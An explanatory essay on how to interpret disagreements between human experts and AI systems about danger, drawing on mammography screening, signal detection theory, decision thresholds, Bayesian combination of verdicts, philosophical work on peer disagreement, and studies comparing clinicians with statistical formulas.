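# When people and AI disagree about danger: interpreting the disagreement and finding out who is right

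## What it means to disagree about danger

People and AI systems now judge many of the same dangers. Both read mammograms for cancer, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and rate chatbot replies for the harm they might do. They often disagree, and then somebody has to decide whose judgment to act on.

Sheila Tooth, 68, from West Sussex, got the all-clear after two radiologists reviewed her mammogram, according to Fox News' *AI detects woman's breast cancer routine screening missed*. Her hospital trust was testing an AI system called Mia, which flagged the same images, and further investigation found a cancer. According to University Hospitals Sussex's *I just feel so lucky*, Mia picked out just under 10% of the mammograms in the test for a clinical panel to re-read. The panel recalled 11 women, of whom five had cancer and six had a false alarm.

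Tooth's mammogram was a disputed case, meaning that one side called it dangerous and the other called it safe. The diagnosis showed who was right about her, but not why they had disagreed. The radiologists may have overlooked the spot, or they may have noticed it and thought it too unlikely to be cancer to justify a recall. A radiologist who estimates a 1% risk that a faint spot is cancer and does not recall the patient has not necessarily made a mistake.

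### The basic measures

A risk assessment is a judgment of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It can be a probability (a 3% chance of cancer), a grade, or just an alarm. Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. In the Hong Kong Health Bureau's *Management of Mammography Results*, grade 3 means up to a 2% chance of malignancy, and grade 4 means a chance above 2% and below 95%.

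To score such judgments, a study needs a reference standard, which is whatever it treats as the truth about a case. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) counted a woman as having cancer if tissue analysis confirmed it or if she received a diagnosis during at least a year of follow-up. That standard is relatively good but still imperfect. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) points out that the pathologist may examine a different spot from the one the radiologist saw, and that tissue analysis is mostly done on people already suspected of having the disease. For the rest, "safe" often means that years passed without symptoms. The paper also warns against letting the system under test help decide the truth, because the system would then be scored partly against its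 own verdicts.

In ordinary British practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. Clarisse de Vries, who led a Scottish study of AI in screening, says in the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* that they miss about 20% of cancers and that about one in five of the women they recall has cancer. The invented numbers below describe a service that does about that well with 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer.

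| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,580 | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a rater flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of safe cases that a rater does not flag (9,580 of 9,900, or 96.8%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous (80 of 400, or 20%).

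That last figure depends heavily on how common the danger is. If the same readers, with the same sensitivity and specificity, screened 10,000 women of whom 1,000 had cancer, they would flag 800 women with cancer and about 291 without. Then 73% of their flags would be correct, though they would be no better at reading mammograms.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a rater gives 200 women a 3% risk each, about six should have cancer. If 20 do, the rater has understated the risk more than threefold.

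Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same verdict, and researchers usually correct it for chance. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared radiologists with a computer-aided detection system on 454 cancers in the opposite breast of women previously treated for breast cancer. Both found 205, neither found 145, the software alone found 66 and the radiologists alone found 38. They therefore agreed on 350 of 454, or 77%. The software flagged 60% of the cases and the radiologists 54%, and two raters flagging cases at random at those rates would agree about 51% of the time. The statistic kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.77 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.54 using unrounded figures. On a common scale used by van Winkel and colleagues, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate"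 agreement.

In 145 of those 350 agreements, both sides missed a cancer that doctors then found by ultrasound or other means. Agreement is weak evidence of truth, and weaker when one rater has seen the other's answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict or its failure to flag anything despite contrary evidence, remains a concern in mammography. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on software that tells radiologists how reliable the AI's reading of a mammogram is.

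### Five sources of disagreement

Two raters can reach opposite verdicts because they have different information or because one makes better use of the same information. They may also set different thresholds for raising an alarm or mean different things by "danger", and at least one of them may be inconsistent from one occasion to the next. Real disputes often have several of these causes.

Differences in information are easy to overlook because both sides seem to be examining the same case. In some of the datasets that van Winkel and colleagues used, the radiologists could consult a woman's earlier mammograms, while the AI system, Lunit's Insight MMG, did not process them. A radiologist who can see that a shadow has not changed in six years has private information (relevant facts that the other side lacks) and may clear it with good reason. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*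 (2026) treats the person's evidence and the AI's evidence as two sets of cues from a common pool and uses a coefficient to represent how much they overlap. How much the AI can add depends on how much of its evidence the person lacks, and people can lose even that benefit by using its output badly.

Sometimes a person and an AI see the same thing and disagree about whether it counts as a danger. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of prostate biopsy. Only high-grade prostate cancer benefits from early treatment, and they class finding a low-grade cancer as overdiagnosis. If a man has a low-grade tumour, software built to flag any cancer would flag him and a urologist looking for high-grade cancer would not, though both had read his case correctly.

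The problem is worse when there is no biopsy to check against. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies on mental health, and one was consistently the strictest and saw more potential harm in the replies than the other two did. If they had shared a standard and applied it carelessly, each should have been stricter than the others on some replies and more lenient on others.

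Random inconsistency shifts judgments in both directions. A radiologist may clear an image on Friday afternoon that she would have flagged on Monday morning. Giving the same rater the same case twice, without saying so, can reveal this. Image-reading software usually gives the same result for the same image if its version and settings are fixed, but products change. Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, studied three commercial AI services on Moscow mammograms from 2020 to 2022, and two of the three changed version in that period.

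The two remaining explanations are differences in skill and in thresholds. People and machines can differ in skill on identical evidence, and each may be better at part of the job. Swets and colleagues observed in 2000 that a computer will check every relevant feature in every case, whereas people tend to stop searching once they have noticed a few striking ones, though people still saw features that computers missed. Newer systems also have weaknesses. In the small sample of van Winkel and colleagues, the cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for those that human readers missed. A difference in thresholds is harder to spot, because it looks like a difference in skill on a simple tally of hits and misses.

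### Signal detection theory

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists then adopted it. It provides separate measures of how well a rater can tell dangerous cases from safe ones and how readily the rater raises an alarm.

Swets and colleagues use the example of pressure in the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their example, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either group, so no rule based on pressure alone can avoid errors. A doctor has to pick a threshold, say 30, and diagnose glaucoma at or above it. Lowering the threshold to 20 catches more glaucoma but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold doesn't change the overlap between the two groups. Only better evidence, or better use of the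 evidence, will shrink that overlap.

In their mammography example, a radiologist who acts on any cancer risk above 5% might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. If she lowers her threshold to 2%, she might catch 95% and wrongly flag 50%. To check whether she has become better at finding cancer, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. A more skilled rater has a higher curve, whereas changing the threshold only moves a rater along the curve she already has.

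A standard shortcut is to assume that the evidence for dangerous and for safe cases follows two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, written d′, is z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The 5% threshold gives 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 and the 2% threshold gives 1.64 − 0 = 1.64. So the radiologist's skill has hardly changed, and nearly all of the difference is in how readily she raises an alarm. A rater who caught 95% of cancers while wrongly flagging only 20% of healthy women would have a d′ of about 2.5 and would be more skilled.

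The area under the ROC curve measures the same skill on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). It equals the chance that a rater, shown one mammogram with cancer and one without, correctly identifies the one with cancer. For the radiologist in the example, it is about 0.88 at either threshold.

Changing the cut-off moves an AI system along its curve in the same way. Pamova and colleagues tried two cut-offs on their three services, using radiologists' grades as the reference standard. With the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, the highest sensitivity among the services was 72% and the lowest specificity was 75%. With the cut-off they proposed, the highest sensitivity was 99% and the lowest specificity was 48%. Someone who compared a radiologist with the software at only one of these cut-offs could badly misjudge how the two differ.

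The cut-offs researchers choose determine which cases count as disputed. van Winkel and colleagues treated an AI score above 10% as a recall, on the vendor's advice, and did the same with any human grade above BI-RADS 2. Pamova and colleagues counted BI-RADS 3 as normal. If a radiologist gives a mammogram grade 3 and the AI passes it, they disagree under van Winkel's rule but agree under Pamova's.

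### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the risk that a case is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, both measured against what the correct decision would have cost in the same case. Raising the alarm is an error only if the case is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Staying silent is an error only if the case is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

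p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

Pauker and Kassirer applied this kind of reasoning to medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which sets one threshold for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without testing.

Two raters can agree on the facts about a mammogram, including that the risk of cancer is 3%, and still give opposite verdicts because they weigh errors differently. If one rater considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold for flagging a case is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If the other considers a miss 19 times as bad, his threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the first rater's expected harm is 0.03 × 99 = 2.97 from not flagging the case and 0.97 from flagging it, so she flags it. The second rater's expected harm is 0.03 × 19 = 0.57 from not flagging it and also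 0.97 from flagging it, so he clears it. A biopsy won't show which of them was right, because both expected about three in 100 such women to have cancer.

Official thresholds also differ, and they change. NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, sets out when family doctors should refer patients for suspected cancer. Few of its earlier criteria covered symptoms with a positive predictive value (the share of people with the symptom who have cancer) below 5%. The group that wrote the current guideline wanted to catch more cancers, weighed the financial costs and clinical drawbacks of referring more people, and settled on 3% for most urgent referrals of adults. By the rule above, a 3% threshold amounts to treating a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, compared with 19 times at 5%. A patient whose symptoms carry a 4% risk meets the new threshold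 but would not have met most of the old criteria.

A threshold also depends on the action and, to some extent, on the patient. Vickers and colleagues note that a doctor who biopsies the prostate at a 10% risk of high-grade cancer is treating a missed cancer of that kind as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. They would find it unreasonable to require a risk above 20%. A man with young children might want the biopsy at a much lower risk than an older man who dreads the procedure. A skin biopsy is a minor procedure, so a threshold of 2% or 3% can make sense for skin cancer.

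All this assumes that the stated risks match how often the outcome occurs. Vickers and colleagues imagine a prediction model whose outputs have been divided by ten. It still ranks patients in the same order, so its ROC area is unchanged, but it now gives a man with a 40% risk of high-grade cancer a risk of 4%, and he declines the biopsy. The model is wrong about the risk, but someone who sees only the verdicts could mistake this error for a high tolerance for risk. Counting how many of the "4%" patients turned out to have cancer would expose the error.

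## What a disagreement tells an observer

To use a threshold, an observer needs a probability to compare with it. When a person flags a case as dangerous and a machine clears it, an observer who knows how reliable each usually is can work out that probability from the two verdicts, without looking at the case.

### Combining two verdicts

Suppose 1% of cases are dangerous. The person has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the machine has 90% for both.

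A verdict's weight as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how often the rater gives that verdict in dangerous cases divided by how often the rater gives it in safe ones. The person flags 80% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones, so her flag has a likelihood ratio of 16. Her clearance has a ratio of about 0.21, because she clears 20% of dangerous cases and 95% of safe ones. The machine's ratios are 9 for a flag and about 0.11 for a clearance.

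Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. Before anyone looks at a case, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. Assume also that the two sides' errors are independent given the truth. This means that among dangerous cases the machine is just as likely to catch one that the person missed as one that she caught, and that among safe cases its false alarms fall without regard to hers. The two likelihood ratios then multiply:

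odds after both verdicts = odds before × person's ratio × machine's ratio

If only the machine flags the case, the odds of danger are (1/99) × 0.21 × 9, or about 0.019, a probability of 1.9%. If only the person flags it, they are (1/99) × 16 × 0.11, or about 0.018, a probability of 1.8%. If both flag it, they are (1/99) × 16 × 9, or about 1.45, a probability of 59%. Counting 20,000 cases, of which 200 are dangerous, gives the same results.

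| | Dangerous | Safe | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 144 | 99 | 59% |
| Only the machine flags | 36 | 1,881 | 1.9% |
| Only the person flags | 16 | 891 | 1.8% |
| Neither flags | 4 | 16,929 | 0.02% |

Without the machine, a case the person flags would have a 14% chance of being dangerous. The machine's clearance lowers that to 1.8%. Even so, a disputed case is nearly twice as risky as the average case and at least 70 times as risky as one that both clear.

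When a person and an AI disagree about whether a case is dangerous, whichever side says it is safe is right about 98% of the time, mostly because danger is rare. If 10% of cases were dangerous, that figure would fall to about 83%.

Whether to act on a disputed case depends on how much risk warrants action. Someone who acts on any risk above 1% should act on every disputed case in the table, and someone who requires a risk of at least 5% should act on none. The first policy catches 196 of the 200 dangers and raises 2,871 false alarms, while the second catches 144 and raises 99.

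An observer who always believes the same side does worse than one who acts on every disputed case or on none, whichever suits how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The person and the machine are almost equal by d′, the measure of skill from signal detection theory (2.49 for her and 2.56 for the machine), but she is right in 1,897 of the 2,824 disputes, or 67%, because she raises fewer alarms. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1%. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, siding with her in every dispute causes 4,455 units, siding with the machine causes 3,465, and acting on every disputed case causes 2,772. If a miss is only 19 times as bad, siding with her causes 1,575 units, siding with the machine causes 2,185, and acting on no disputed case causes 988.

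### When both sides make the same mistakes

Assuming that people and AI err independently is convenient but often wrong. In the study of breast cancer survivors, 145 of the 454 cancers were missed by both the software and the radiologists. If their misses had been independent, they would have overlapped on only about 85 cancers. Some tumours barely show on a mammogram, and neither software nor radiologists can find a tumour that doesn't show at all.

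Software that learns from experts' labels can also learn the experts' mistakes. The person may also have seen the machine's answer before forming a judgment. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a summary of their work on AI second opinions, Kempt and Nagel (2021) raise the possibility that physicians will consult the machine first and then work backward to a matching diagnosis. They think software that responds only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis, along with physicians' own ethics, could prevent this. If neither does, the second opinion partly repeats the first.

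If the two sides' errors overlap, these counts change even though each side's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, both sides might catch 152 of the 200 dangers instead of 144, and both might raise a false alarm on 495 safe cases instead of 99. The correlation between the two sides' errors would then be about 0.3 among dangerous cases and among safe ones. Among the breast cancer survivors, the correlation was about 0.5.

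| Chance of danger if | Independent errors | Shared misses only | Shared false alarms only | Both shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 59% | 61% | 23% | 23% |
| Only the machine flags | 1.9% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Only the person flags | 1.8% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Neither flags | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.07% |

When the person and the machine tend to miss the same dangers and raise the same false alarms, their agreement is much less informative. The chance of danger after a joint alarm falls from 59% to 23%, and the chance after a joint clearance is about three times as high as it would be without the overlap. The chance of danger when they disagree hardly changes, but only because two effects roughly cancel out. If the machine tends to catch the same dangers as the person, an alarm that she alone raises is less likely to be real. If it tends to be misled by the same false clues,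 its clearance suggests that those clues were absent, so her alarm deserves more attention. Depending on which kind of overlap dominates, the chance of danger after her lone alarm can be anywhere from 0.9% to 3.1%, a range that spans thresholds of 1%, 2% and 3%. An observer therefore needs to know how often the two are wrong together, as well as how accurate each is separately.

Averaging the two probabilities gives poor estimates in the example. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" in which a clinician and an algorithm each give probabilities for the possible diagnoses. It suggests adding the two sets and rescaling them to total 100% as one plausible way to combine them, which is the same as averaging. Taken by itself, the person's flag implies a 14% risk and the machine's implies 8%, so when both flag, the average is 11%, well below the correct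 figure in any column of the table. When only the person flags, the average of her 14% and the machine's 0.1% is 7%, about four times too high if errors are independent. Averaging makes more sense when two raters have studied the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it, because multiplying would then count that evidence twice.

### The debate about peer disagreement

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between epistemic peers, people with the same evidence and equal ability. They ask what each should believe after learning that the other disagrees.

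Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view. Two friends watch a close horse race, and each considers the other an equally good judge. One becomes confident that Horse A won and the other that Horse B did. Elga argues that each should now be 50% confident in their own verdict. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident in her own verdict whenever they disagreed, then after a long series of races she could conclude that she had the better record and was the better judge, even though nobody told her who won. That conclusion seems absurd, as Elga argues. It would be just as absurd for a radiologist to decide that her diagnostic software is poor just because it keeps contradicting her.

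Despite its name, the full view does not always give the two opinions equal weight. A person's confidence that she is right should equal the confidence she would have had before thinking about the case, given what she has since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. If her friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day is hot, she can favour her own answer. She should also favour an adviser she had good reason to consider her superior. Elga says the rule does not in general amount to averaging. In the worked example, it gives the person a 67% chance of being right when she knows only that she and the machine disagree, and about 98% once she knows that she cleared the case and the machine flagged it.

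Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, holds that people respond imperfectly to incomplete evidence and that being rational involves allowing for this. He tests how far the allowance should go with an example that Elga borrows. Two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes $28 while the other calculates $280. The first friend seems entitled to trust her own answer. Elga can accept this, because the first friend would have said beforehand that if she ever found the second's answer absurd, the second had probably made the mistake. That defence weakens if the second friend finds the first's answer just as absurd.

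In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two parties started with. Suppose one person is 80% confident of a hypothesis and the other 20%, and their shared evidence supports 20%. Splitting the difference takes both to 50%, and would have done so whatever the evidence showed. In another example, which is worse for the view, two people misread evidence that supports only 30% confidence, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. If they settle on 80%, the view counts them as rational, although neither has any better grounds than before.

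Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, counts the opinions as evidence alongside the original material. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should still lose some confidence if one colleague after another examines it independently and declares it unsound, because even someone who has reasoned correctly can't be certain of it. But the proof remains strong evidence, and the colleagues' opinions don't cancel it.

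The disagreement is about whether someone may use her own reading of the evidence to decide whose reading is better. The question doesn't arise for an observer who has only the two verdicts, such as a hospital manager looking at a list of flags. Kelly accepts that a third party who knows only the two opinions can reasonably split the difference. If the third party also knows the track records, the calculation above is better still. The radiologist, however, can look at the image again. If she finds something she had overlooked, or an obvious artefact where the software placed its mark, she has learned something new and should use it. If she only feels as sure as before, she has learned much less, because her sensitivity and specificity already measure how well she reads such images. Counting the same impression twice would overstate its weight as evidence.

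### Can a machine be a peer?

An AI system can be a person's peer on Elga's definition, which requires only that the two be equally likely to be mistaken, given that they disagree. Other definitions require intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that those ideas can be applied to AI systems without misdescribing them. In interviews reported in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some clinicians compared an AI tool for detecting melanoma to a more expert colleague, and others to a peer or a less expert one.

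Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, say that a doctor cannot have a peer disagreement with a machine. Two doctors can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree that they need more tests. A diagnostic system doesn't respond to a doctor's reasons, and Kempt and Nagel doubt that methods for explaining its output will solve this, since the doctor has to supply much of the interpretation. They regard a good track record as a general argument that doesn't apply to a specific dispute. They illustrate this with a physician whose colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before they can discuss it. They think the physician should not adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

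This argument is more convincing about responsibility than about evidence. If the colleague was usually right, the note on the file makes that diagnosis more likely, and a physician who had planned no further tests might well order one after reading it. A track record applies to a specific dispute as long as the case resembles the ones that produced the record. The physician can use it to estimate that about 1.9% of cases like this are dangerous, but not to determine whether this patient's case is one of them. The colleague's reasons would help with that.

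One of Kelly's examples can be applied to the AI in such a disagreement. An engineer builds a device, and when it enters a certain state, it rains the next day 70% of the time. Human forecasters are about as reliable. Kelly sees no reason to treat the device's state and a forecaster's opinion differently as evidence, because each is evidence of rain only through its correlation with the weather. He is reluctant to call the device a peer, since it has no beliefs, just as litmus paper doesn't believe that a liquid is acidic, but the device's state is evidence of rain whether or not the device counts as a peer.

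So an unexplained verdict can deserve as much weight as an explained one, but it deserves less when the observer can't tell whether the track record applies, for instance because the hospital uses a different scanner or the vendor has changed the software. An explanation can help the observer tell, and it can also show whether the two sides used the same facts. Kelly notes that someone who learns that a competent peer disagrees will naturally ask why, suspecting that the peer knows something she doesn't. A radiologist who learns that the software flagged a surgical scar she already knew about can discount the flag, but she should take it more seriously if it flagged a cluster of tiny calcium deposits she hadn't noticed. Without an explanation, she has only the average reliability of such flags to go on.

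Pozzi and colleagues discuss a case imagined by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. Grote and Berens thought that deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable because it had probably learned from the opinions of several experts, but they stressed how hard it is to weigh an output whose basis is hidden. Pooling several experts' opinions removes many individual mistakes but not the ones the experts share, and the dermatologist may share those too. Similar confidence also doesn't mean that the two are equally likely to be right if one of them is poorly calibrated.

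Pozzi and colleagues reply that accuracy alone doesn't make a system an expert to whom doctors should defer, and that published claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. The second complaint has to be checked for each system. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, found that most authors it covered expected physicians to keep their authority and their responsibility for the outcome. Someone can hold that view and still think the machine is more likely to be right.

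### Asking for another opinion

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician's diagnosis needs a second opinion from another physician only if the AI system contradicts it. They argue that this uses the system's efficiency while leaving people responsible for every diagnosis.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object to the second half of the rule. A physician and a machine can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong, so agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. If justifying agreement also requires another physician, every case will need one and the machine will save no time. They see this as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

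The worked example suggests that they are half right. With independent errors, the rule sends 2,824 of the 20,000 cases to another physician, including 52 dangerous ones. Extending it to the 16,933 cases that both sides cleared could uncover at most four more dangers, or 12 with the overlapping errors described above. A second physician's time is clearly best spent on disputed cases. But 41% of joint alarms are false even when errors are independent, and 77% are false when both kinds of error overlap. The rule would treat joint alarms as confirmed diagnoses, but each one needs a further check before a doctor does anything drastic in response.

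Pozzi and colleagues object that the debate fits simple diagnoses better than treatment decisions. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of intestinal bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. The doctor has talked to the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding. The system has compared the patient's data with records of similar patients. Both recommendations are cautious, but one guards against the clot and the other against a bleed. Calling another doctor could cause a dangerous delay and might only produce a third recommendation. The doctor could instead settle on a short course of blood thinners, which takes account of both views.

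They conclude that a standard procedure for every kind of disagreement would be a mistake. They are probably right about a case like this one, because the two sides differ over facts and values and a compromise exists. But a screening service has no compromise available when it decides whether to recall a woman. It may also have thousands of disputed mammograms to deal with, so it needs a rule, even if the rule allows exceptions.

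### The broken leg

The best-known argument for exceptions comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't take into account. The clinician can confidently predict that he will stay at home. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* explains that the broken leg is objective, easy to establish accurately and closely tied to the outcome. Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have such clear information, so they can rarely if ever justify disregarding a valid formula.

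A clinician who thinks she has found a broken leg too often can do worse than the formula she overrules, even if she is right every time there really is one. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. In ten of the cases it gets wrong, the clinician knows a decisive fact, and overruling the formula there raises the total to 810. Now suppose she also overrules it in 90 other cases that only seem exceptional, and the formula was right in 72 of them. She corrects 18 errors and introduces 72, which lowers the total to 756, fewer than the formula got right alone. At that rate, about 17 false exceptions would cancel the benefit of the ten real ones.

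If both kinds of error are equally bad, overruling the formula helps only when it is wrong in more than half of the cases that the person overrules. When misses are much worse than false alarms, a person can reasonably overrule a clearance on weaker grounds but needs stronger grounds to cancel an alarm.

Knowing something the machine doesn't is also no reason to throw away its estimate. Elga describes a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain, unaware that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. If seeding multiplies the odds of rain by ten, they rise from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19, and the probability rises from 5% to about 34%. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a patient's mother and sister had breast cancer can raise the software's estimate if it doesn't already account for the family history.

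Few facts justify overruling a formula as clearly as a broken leg does, and the person who overrules it is badly placed to judge whether her own reason is that strong. Researchers who know what happened afterwards can use records of many such decisions to check whether people's departures from the formula reflect real information.

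## Predictions checked against what later happened

### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists made such checks decades before hospitals had diagnostic software. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In every study, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, even though many of the formulas were not the best available. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, concludes that his early finding has held up.

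*Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) found the same pattern across nearly 100 studies. In one example, pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated several features of each biopsy, then its overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the feature ratings did predict survival, though only modestly, so the pathologists had seen the relevant signs but combined them poorly.

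*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions about health and behaviour with those made by formulas. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. More experienced clinicians had no clear advantage, and clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person. In an earlier discussion of the same research, Grove and Meehl counted eight studies that favoured the clinicians, which they attributed to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula.

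Results for medical diagnosis are less one-sided. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 46 comparisons between doctors and statistical rules, covering conditions from blood clots to broken ankles. In 36 of them, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases, and in nine of those 36 the rule also sent fewer people for needless tests or treatment. In another six, the rule missed more cases without reducing needless tests or treatment. Sanders and colleagues suspect that most of the differences come from how much evidence of disease the rule and the doctors each required before counting a patient as positive.

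In one study, doctors assessed 8,138 emergency patients for a blood clot in the lung, and researchers applied a checklist that clears a patient only if no warning sign is present. The doctors flagged 71% of the patients with clots and cleared 69% of those without, while the checklist flagged 96% and cleared 25%. The two were about equally good at telling patients with clots from patients without them (d′ was 1.05 for the doctors and 1.08 for the checklist), even though the checklist flagged far more patients.

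Most of the studies that Sanders and colleagues found had weaknesses, and the most common one probably made the rules look more accurate than they were. The doctors could also examine the patient, and many recorded the rule's warning signs before giving their own estimate, which may have made that estimate more accurate. Meehl's result is therefore a good reason to distrust a clinician who has only the same file as the formula, but a weaker reason to distrust one who has examined the patient.

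### Testing for heart attacks

Comparing overall accuracy doesn't show who is right when the two sides disagree. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied the disagreements, using 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. A doctor who suspects a blocked coronary artery can order a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries to look for the blockage. Doctors ordered one of these tests after 2.9% of visits. Of the patients they tested, 14.6% then had a stent or a bypass operation, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer took to mean the test had found a treatable blockage.

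They trained an algorithm to predict that result from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, then applied it to patients whose records they had left out of the training. When a doctor had ordered a test and the algorithm predicted low risk, the results mostly supported the algorithm. Among tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk, about 1% had a treatable blockage, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing the lowest fifth cost about $1.35 million for each year of life gained. The average for all tests, just under $90,000, looks acceptable because it combines these tests with more worthwhile ones. If a year of life is worth $150,000, 62% of the tests were not worth doing.

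The opposite dispute, in which the algorithm predicts a high risk and the doctor orders no test, is harder to settle because nobody knows what a test would have shown. Researchers call this problem selective labels. The algorithm's own estimates can't replace the missing results. If they were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would have uncovered 2,738 blockages, ten times as many as the doctors' tests had found in the same sample, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered that implausible. The doctors also had information that the algorithm lacked, namely each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added the ECGs for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients, so doctors evidently had good reasons for skipping many of these tests.

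Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted how many untested patients died, had dangerous heart rhythms or were diagnosed late with a heart attack over the next 30 days. Widely used guidelines call for considering a test when the risk of such events is above 2%. Among all the untested patients they studied, the rate was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone. In the two highest-risk groups, which made up 0.9% of the untested, it was 8.3%. About 92% of patients in these groups had no such event, so the doctors' decision did no visible harm to most of them, but the groups' risk was still about four times the level at which doctors are supposed to consider a test.

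The doctors might have recognised the danger but decided that these patients were too frail for invasive treatment. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded everyone who had an ECG, because doctors give one to anyone they even slightly suspect of having a heart problem, whether or not they could operate. Doctors seem not to have suspected a problem in the patients who remained. In the highest-risk group of those patients, 4.3% had an event within 30 days.

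The best evidence comes from comparing triage shifts. Some shifts sent more patients for testing than others, and patients didn't choose which shift they arrived on. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to survival. But among the highest-risk fifth, the one-year death rate was 2.6 percentage points (about a third) lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest. This result doesn't rely on the 2% guideline or on guesses about what the doctors were thinking. High-testing shifts might also have given better care in other ways, but then lower-risk patients should have benefited too.

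The size of the problem is much less certain than its existence. Estimates of how many tests doctors should have added range from 16% to nearly 100% of the number they already did.

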